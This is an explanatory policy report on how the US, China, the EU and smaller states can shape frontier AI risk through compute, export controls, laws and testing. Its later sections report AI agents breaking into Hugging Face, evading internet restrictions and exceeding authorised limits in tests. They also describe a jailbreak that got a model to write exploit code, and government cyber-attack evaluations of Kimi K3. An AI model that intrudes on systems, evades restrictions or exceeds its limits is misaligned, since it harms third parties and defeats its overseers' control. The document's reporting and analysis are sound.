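# Which states' policies most affect frontier AI risk, and how much smaller countries can influence them

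## What gives a government power over frontier AI, and which governments have it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train such models, and nearly all of them work in the United States or China. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Frontier AI risk is the risk of large-scale harm from these models through misuse, loss of human control, or conflict between states over them. People in every country face this risk, and most of them live under governments with no direct power over the developers.

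Because of that concentration, the United States and China are the leading states in frontier AI. Every other state, including Germany and India, is a smaller country by comparison. Some smaller countries, and the European Union as a bloc, are middle powers, which host no frontier developer but have influence through their market, industry, expertise or diplomacy. How much any of them can do depends on which stages of a model's life cycle they can affect, and on whether they have something that a developer or a leading state needs.

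### The stages at which a government can act

A frontier model starts with compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, so chip supply is the first stage at which a government can act. The next stage is training, when the developer runs huge amounts of data through the chips for weeks or months to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer's staff then use the model internally, for instance to write code and help build its successor. At release, some developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, creating an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can run. The last stage is use by customers.

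Suppose a model can guide a person of modest skill through making a nerve agent. A rule on use makes this a crime, so the police can prosecute the person afterwards if they find him. A rule on release might prevent the attack if pre-release tests reveal the ability. Neither rule helps if thieves copy the parameters from the developer's servers before release, or if the model causes damage while engineers are still using it in-house. A rule on training can apply early enough to address these risks. It might require the developer to meet a security standard before the training run begins, or to stop the run when a dangerous ability appears.

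The timing matters more when a developer releases a model's weights openly, because nobody can recall them once they are published. A developer that sells access can still cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025. Developers released 45 of them through an API, a connection to the developer's own servers. The second most common form was open weights with no restriction on use.

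A rule on training has to rely on forecasts, because nobody knows everything a model can do before it exists, so it will sometimes delay a harmless model. Only a government with some control over the developer or its chips can enforce such a rule. Very few parliaments can therefore stop a training run, although any parliament can ban a use of AI on its own territory.

### Five sources of power

Legal authority over the developer is the most direct source of power. A government that can fine a company, search its offices or prosecute its directors can influence every stage of the company's AI work, including training and internal use that outsiders don't see. It can also affect foreign users through the company. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check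 users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

Developers often rent their compute, so a government with authority over a developer may not have authority over the data centre it uses. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, reports in *AI Chip Owners* that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A government with authority over a data centre could make its operator keep records, check what customers run, or refuse service. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins suggested that this could help states with no other means of enforcing AI rules, because officials can observe and measure compute more easily than data or algorithms.

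Governments can also control inputs further up the supply chain. This control is strongest at a chokepoint, a step that few firms can perform and that others cannot quickly replace. The usual legal tool is an export control, a law requiring a government licence before a good, technology or service may go to foreign buyers. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. Such positions give governments power because buyers cannot quickly replace a lost supplier. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that chip production had become a binding constraint on new AI compute in 2026, and that new factories take years to build.

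A government can also set conditions for selling in its market. These conditions most easily affect how models are released and used, since a company can offer a different product in each country, or none. They affect training only if the company decides that one model for all markets is cheaper than two. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU for this reason.

The remaining form of influence is informing or persuading others, which requires no authority over them but leaves them free to ignore it. A government may run an AI safety or security institute, a public body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and share the results with developers or the US government. Private individuals and groups can also campaign to change the policy of another country's government, which is called transnational advocacy.

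### A test of effect

A government can have one of these sources of power without changing anything with it. A policy matters for frontier AI risk only if it leads a developer or a leading government to do something it would not have done anyway, after accounting for relocation, evasion and retaliation.

Moving AI work to another country can cost a developer very little. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors note that a developer who rents public cloud compute must choose the region where the work runs. If one host country imposes a burdensome rule, the developer can choose another region and produce the same model there.

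The best data on evasion comes from the American export controls on AI chips for China. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that through the end of 2025 smugglers brought in chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s (an AI chip launched in 2023). The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. Trade records suggest one possible route. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Chinese buyers also turned to domestic suppliers. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of compute in China, at least on rated performance, after tighter controls on one Nvidia chip paused official exports.

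Even so, the controls partly pass the test. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of its findings, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the controls limit the most important ways for Huawei to catch up. Smuggling and substitution weakened the controls but left much of their effect. A smaller country's policy would have to withstand both with far less leverage.

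Retaliation is harder to measure, because the threat alone may be enough to stop a policy. Brookings lists ways the United States could respond if middle powers built a joint AI programme it disliked. It could attach licence conditions to advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, or bring security relationships into the dispute. These are forecasts, but the South Korean or Dutch government would have to weigh them before acting.

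### Models and money by country

Published counts of each country's notable AI models for 2025 differ. Stanford HAI, using Epoch's database as of 12 February 2026, first counted 50 for the United States, 30 for China, 5 for South Korea, and one each for France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. South Korea's science ministry then asked for a recheck of the Korean models, and Stanford agreed to raise the Korean count to eight, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*. The ministry's later figures, which Brookings repeats, are 59 for the United States, 35 for China and 8 for South Korea. Epoch keeps adding past models to its database, which probably explains why the American and Chinese counts also rose, though the ratio between them barely changed.

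Neither set counts frontier models. Epoch's staff choose "notable" models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation rates. A model belongs to a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so some models count twice. A small model also counts as much as a huge one. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the commentator Dror Poleg instead adds up the estimated training compute of the models in the same database. The United States and China account for nearly all of it in data to August 2026.

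In August 2026 the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked South Korea the "clear third" in AI, behind the United States and China, according to Money Today (2026). Brookings judges that Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. The South Korean government therefore has legal authority over several capable developers, but so far none at the frontier.

The gap in private investment is wider than the gap in models. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States, $12.4 billion in China and $5.9 billion in the United Kingdom. South Korea received $1.8 billion and Japan $1.1 billion. The thirteen countries listed after China together received $37.5 billion, about 13% of the American figure.

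China's private investment figure is too low as a measure of national effort because it leaves out much state funding. Chinese authorities run "guidance funds", which are meant to earn a return and serve government priorities, and these put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private AI investment since 2013 totals $131.8 billion in China and $757.3 billion in the United States. Adding the $184 billion brings China's total to about $316 billion, or 42% of the American total. This comparison is rough because the periods don't match, the figures may overlap, and state money after 2023 is missing. But it suggests that the true ratio of American to Chinese investment, at least over the longer period, is much closer to 2 to 1 than to the 23 to 1 of the 2025 private figures.

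Figures for private investment also leave out what large companies spend from their own revenue. Brookings expects five American firms to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. The EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money for large AI data centres and hopes to attract at least €20 billion more. Its programme opened for bids in July 2026.

### Where the compute is

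In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance was in the United States and 15% was in China. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common type of AI chip.) The estimate is based on a list of about 500 large systems that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* from company announcements, existing lists and web searches. They estimate that the list captures only 10–20% of world capacity but believe the split between countries is broadly representative.

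In October 2026, Epoch estimated from customs records and data on domestic chip production that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips that China makes itself), and about 18% everywhere else. The difference from the earlier figure of 15% for China is not evidence of a decline, because the earlier method adds up known clusters and the newer one follows chips. The American share is nearly the same under both methods, which is a reason to trust it.

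Ownership is similarly lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American but own data centres in many countries, so a chip's location only partly determines who has power over it.

### Three layers of compute sovereignty

Many governments now want "compute sovereignty", meaning control over the computing power their economies depend on. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, divides it into three layers: how much AI compute is located in a country, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and that of the companies that supply the chips.

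The territorial layer already excludes most countries. The researchers counted 132 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) with AI chips across nine large cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe, ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported. The regions were in 33 countries, and in nine of those the chips were suitable only for running finished models. The United States had 26 regions, China 22 and the EU 27. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. These counts don't measure the regions' size, so they make the EU look equal to the United States, although Epoch's figures clearly show that it isn't.

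At the second layer, ownership, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have domestic providers running AI data centres on their own soil. This list is somewhat too short, because a census of nine big providers will miss small local ones. At the third layer, chip supply, nearly every country depends on Nvidia, and therefore on American export law.

The ownership layer has legal force because states claim jurisdiction based on nationality as well as territory. The territorial principle gives a government authority over what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle gives it authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. An American company's data centre in Norway is therefore subject to both Norwegian and American jurisdiction.

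*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this happens. It covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, found in 123 of the 193 countries searched, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. It uses reported investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. US companies operate 18% of the projects, but those projects account for 48% of the investment. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the US share of investment is 56%. Projects run by Chinese companies account for 5% of all investment, and those with confirmed domestic operators for 11%. The researchers found no operator for projects accounting for the other 36%.

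From this they estimate how much of the world's compute Washington could claim authority over. An industry estimate places 54% of capacity inside the United States, and American operators run 48% of the rest by value:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

So the American reach would be about 76%, or 80% with the AI share of 56%. This calculation counts every project without a known operator as beyond American reach. Among projects with a known operator, US firms run about 75% by value, and using that share would raise the result to nearly 89%. Including the missing data on China would lower the result, because US operators are rarer there. Richardson and colleagues call 76% an initial estimate, and it is useful only as an order of magnitude.

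Whether jurisdiction gives a government control depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements with the host government. The team expects that the US government would have to negotiate. There is less room for negotiation over chips, because they were American-designed in every AI project where the team could identify them.

Governments that try to escape foreign dependence at one layer tend to remain dependent at the next. Japan's Noetra project, which builds AI for robots and factories, has Japanese investors, developers and data, but its planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips leaves it exposed to US jurisdiction. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* describes the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act as setting four tiers of European ownership and location for cloud services, which addresses the first two layers. American firms sell "sovereign" AI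 packages abroad, and Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these often rearrange a country's dependencies. A February 2026 Brookings report recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies layer by layer and spreads them across suppliers and partners.

### A host state: the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates illustrates both the power a government gains from hosting AI data centres and the limits of that power. In Lehdonvirta's October 2023 census, the country had three cloud regions, none with GPUs. In May 2025 the Emirati and American governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, at the time the largest such plan outside the United States. All the world's AI data centres had 29.6 gigawatts in Stanford HAI's latest count. The campus will include Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster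 that OpenAI is developing with the Emirati company G42 and with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Its first 200 megawatts are expected in 2026, according to Perera in the newsletter *The Sovereign AI Stack*.

The Emirates have strong territorial power over the campus, because they control its land and electricity supply and their law applies there. Ownership is mixed, since G42 builds the campus and American companies help to operate it. The Emirates have almost no power over the chips, because Nvidia needs American permission to ship them there.

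If Abu Dhabi required every developer to pass a safety test before training a model on the campus, OpenAI could move the training run to Texas, where Oracle is building a larger cluster for it, and the US government could withhold the next delivery of chips. The model would probably turn out much the same. Abu Dhabi would have somewhat more leverage if compute stays scarce, because a developer with no spare capacity elsewhere could not leave without delay. Emirati officials would have had their best chance before construction, when they could still make safety conditions part of the deal. The UAE can also bargain with its money, since MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, is a partner in OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States, though other investors could replace it.

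Few states are strong in more than one or two of the five sources of power. The ratings below are rough judgements, especially in the last two columns, which no dataset measures.

| State | Legal authority over developers | Authority over compute | Control of an input | Control of a market | Ability to inform or persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong: most frontier developers | Strong: 72% of AI compute since 2022, plus operators abroad | Strong: chip design | Strong | Strong: largest pool of AI talent |
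| China | Strong over its own developers | Strong at home, slight abroad | Some: critical minerals | Strong over Chinese firms, weak over American ones | Strong: most AI research papers |
| European Union | Weak: no frontier developer | Moderate: many sites, often with foreign owners | Strong: Dutch chipmaking machines | Strong | Moderate |
| Taiwan | None | Slight | Strong: TSMC's factories | Slight | Slight |
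| South Korea | Moderate: capable developers below the frontier | Moderate | Strong: memory chips | Moderate | Moderate |
| Japan | Weak | Moderate, with American chips | Strong: materials and equipment | Moderate | Moderate |
| United Kingdom | Partial: Google DeepMind works in London under a US parent | Slight | Slight | Moderate | Strong for its size: AI Security Institute |
| United Arab Emirates | None over frontier developers | Moderate if the campus goes ahead, with American operators and chips | Some: capital and energy | Slight | Slight |
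| Most other states | None | None, or enough only to run finished models | None | Slight alone | Some, through experts and diplomacy |

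## What can the United States government make its AI developers do?

The US government can force a developer to withdraw a frontier model within hours, as it did in June 2026. But Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to train their models safely or test them before release. A few US states have passed the laws that come closest to this, and the White House has tried to override those laws.

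### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was made generally available. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners to use in defending computer systems. The Trump administration had tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report cited by 9to5Mac.

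Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable around its safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Their report reached the government. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

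Anthropic could not comply just by blocking users abroad, because American export law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer in California, even one on Anthropic's own staff. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not screen users by nationality. Its other models stayed available.

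Access returned in stages. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos restrictions. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic reopened Fable to the public on 1 July.

Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Anthropic also trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

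It is unclear how much danger the order averted. Anthropic reports that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, attackers lost little when Fable became unavailable. But Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that finding, and the government never published its own evidence. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also notes a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company.

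The legal basis is also uncertain. Lutnick relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against diverting exports to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a Mondaq article by lawyers at Mayer Brown, calls this use of both provisions novel. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would let the department control remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the customer wins, the government could lose the fastest tool it has used on a developer.

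### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two smaller models to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, though not ordered it to. Roytburg and Nolan report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) that OpenAI gave officials the names of customers and the officials responded with feedback. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

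The Commerce Department approved a wider release after further testing, according to an Axios report cited in Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but the request was probably harder to refuse because the company had just seen what the government could do to a competitor.

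In both episodes, the government changed what the developer did, since Anthropic had no plan to withdraw its models and OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 more widely. But the episodes also show that this power is narrow. Both developers had already trained their models, and the government did not require either to train its next one differently. The Anthropic order affected internal use only by cutting off the company's foreign employees, and it worked only because Anthropic had not published the models' weights.

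### Testing, contracts and investigations

The federal government's AI testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It tested Fable's safeguards before and after the June changes and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extraordinarily strong. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework for early access to new models, for up to 30 days before wider release. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked a Biden-era requirement that companies submit safety test results to the government.

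Anthropic has since promised more than the executive order calls for. It will give officials early access to the safeguards as well as the models, assign engineers to help the evaluators, and set aside compute for government testing. Not all of this is new, since Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. A developer could still refuse to take part, but after June it would know that the department running the tests can also restrict its sales.

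The government can also set conditions as a customer. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) gives the example of America.gov, a federal website with an AI chatbot, whose suppliers must not retain users' data. Officials could require safety tests in the same way. But such terms bind only companies that want the contract, and a developer with enough private customers can turn it down.

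The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). This would give the government access to internal records that developers would not volunteer. But the FTC usually punishes companies after they have misled or harmed people, and it doesn't approve models in advance.

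In October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it must report by early 2027. Clayton wants a process for reporting AI incidents and is considering making it mandatory (MeriTalk, 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). He cited a test in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said officials told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repeat. But the Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so Congress or another agency would have to impose a reporting duty.

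### The White House Accord

The federal initiative that comes closest to addressing training is a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI.

Each company agreed to monitor its models during training as well as after release. The monitoring should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking or gaining access to systems in ways the developer did not intend. An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and oversee the process.

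The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and described the approach as self-policing. The text leaves open whether Congress should eventually turn the commitments into law.

On 3 December the companies and officials set dates for the commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. Many developers already had internal safety teams, so the outside auditors are more likely than those teams to make a difference, provided the companies give them real access. A company that falsely claimed to have met its commitments might also face action by the FTC, which can treat such claims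 as deceptive.

### The dispute over binding rules

The administration mainly argues that heavy regulation would slow American developers and threaten the country's lead in AI. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Clayton wants the government to stay informed without holding developers back. Officials also argue that existing law is enough to punish misconduct, and the Super Intelligence Force is studying how liability law might apply to AI companies.

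Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, also warns that large companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition, because they can afford compliance costs that small rivals cannot. This is a reasonable concern about rules that cover everyone. It has less force against the main bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Few small companies could pay for a training run of that size. But a challenger would start to face the compliance costs as it caught up.

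Critics respond that the government already restricts developers, but without rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the use of older laws a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, describes an informal system with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Without published criteria or an appeal process, officials could favour one company over another, and developers could not tell in advance what would make a model acceptable.

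Anthropic criticised the June order on similar grounds but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued for doing so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. It also warned that applying the order's standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

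Others want duties that apply before an emergency. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and a government power to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. The case for reporting is especially strong because officials learned of the Fable jailbreak from the work of another company's researchers, and they cannot count on that happening each time.

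### Why a few US states matter more than most countries

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered in California, so the state has direct legal authority over three leading frontier developers. No government outside the United States has that authority.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of how they assess the risks of using models internally. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or notify the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The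 law also protects employees who report dangers.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with its revenue. Each developer writes its own plan, so the state can punish a company for not following its plan but not for writing a weak one. The state cannot use the law to block a training run or a release.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar publication duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring safety audits. In autumn 2026 California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which matters because an audit by an incompetent or friendly firm would be worth little.

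These laws can benefit people far outside the states that passed them. A developer usually trains one model for all its customers, so the risk plan it publishes for California covers the same model that people use in Kenya. But so far, the laws mainly make companies disclose what they do. Many developers published safety plans before SB 53, so the law's clearest addition is that a company can no longer drop its plan without legal consequences.

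### Federal attempts to override the states

The technology industry wants a federal law that would override, or pre-empt, state AI laws, because it would prefer one rule to fifty. Its trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. It is easier to accept the more modest point that conflicting definitions and duties raise costs, particularly for small firms.

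Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. The president then tried to act without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

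Federal pressure has sometimes worked where legal authority was lacking or untested. In February 2026 the White House told a Republican leader in Utah's senate by letter that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill with the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53 and similar duties. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may have encouraged the change, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

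Successive proposals in Congress would pre-empt less state law. A bipartisan House draft in June would have pre-empted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed pre-emption of this kind. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would instead stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. On 19 November, Trahan proposed making the bill a "floor" that would leave stricter state laws in force. Politico reported that her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

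The November 2026 elections made a floor more likely. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and they take control in January 2027. They still lack the 60 Senate votes usually needed to end debate and are well short of the two-thirds majorities that would override a veto. A binding federal law will therefore need Republican support, and Obernolte has not yet agreed to Trahan's changes. Until Congress acts, the state laws stand unless a court strikes them down.

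### Do the companies make the decisive choices anyway?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training without any American government requiring it. In July a large number of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it later paused for two weeks the part of its training that prepares models for deployment, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

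OpenAI went further in September, announcing a broad pause on training and tool use for its most capable models after another agent got around internet restrictions. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By comparison, the government's June interventions delayed public access to finished models by a few weeks. This suggests that companies currently have far more influence than Washington over what happens during training.

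That is partly because Washington has chosen not to legislate. A company can also end its own pause whenever it wants, and its managers decide when the new safeguards are good enough. While OpenAI waits, Google can keep training, and the fear of falling behind gives OpenAI a reason to resume early. The companies could try to slow down together, but they would risk breaking competition law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Congress could remove the antitrust risk by authorising joint pauses, or it could impose the same limits on every American developer.

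## How much do China's policies matter?

Beijing has legal authority over companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so it can influence what they build. Any limits Congress placed on American developers would not bind these companies. China's policies also affect people who never use a Chinese service, because these companies publish the weights of some of their best models. And American politicians cite Chinese competition as a reason not to regulate AI, which gives China some influence over US policy whether or not Beijing wants it.

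### What Beijing requires of its developers

Chinese developers must register the AI services they offer to the public and put them through a security assessment. The state also regulates what these services may generate and how companies label AI-made content. In July 2026 it added rules on services that imitate human interaction.

These duties apply to public services, so they mainly affect how models are released and used. They give officials much less control over a model that a company trains and uses only in-house. They may influence training indirectly, since a developer who expects an assessment will prepare the model to pass it. But a model that follows rules on content and labelling can still help a hacker. When British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a network.

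The Chinese government could probably go much further. Sky News Arabia (2026) reported that, around the end of November, US agencies warned that some Chinese regulations could let Beijing seize the assets of companies that comply with American sanctions or export controls, and that China might stop some managers and staff from entering or leaving the country. China's commerce ministry replied that the rules do not target any particular country. A government with such powers could presumably halt a training run at Moonshot at least as quickly as Washington took Claude Fable 5 off the market.

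Xi Jinping has endorsed the general aim of keeping AI safe. At the White House in September 2026, he said China and the US both had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. But Moonshot can't tell from this statement which dangers to test for or when to stop training.

### How close Chinese models are to the frontier

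In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing body, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable model from any Chinese developer at the time, but still behind the leading American ones. Since then the gap has narrowed in at least one area. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, a category Chinese companies now lead, moved closer to the best closed models on hacking tasks during 2026.

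The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators gave each model initial access to the network and limited how much text it could process.

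Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that had led open-weight models at hacking in June, reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the strongest closed models.

The gap was wider on the hardest part of the work. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well a model can turn 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

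These results are preliminary. Ten attempts are too few to give precise completion rates, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it access and tells it to. It might be much less successful against a bank with a security team.

The tests also allow a rough estimate of the lag. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, but none finished it. By July, Kimi K3 could get about halfway through such an attack and occasionally finish. If the two simulations are similarly hard, Kimi K3 was perhaps half a year behind the American frontier at this skill. The lag may be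 longer or shorter for other skills.

The gap in compute is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's six leading AI companies also have less money to spend, since their AI revenue is about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

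The Huawei figure understates what Chinese developers can use, because they also have Nvidia chips that they bought, smuggled or rented abroad despite American export controls. Even so, they stay surprisingly close to American developers with much less compute. One possible reason is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is weak at writing exploits. If the public versions of American models refuse requests to write exploits, Moonshot would have few good answers to copy.

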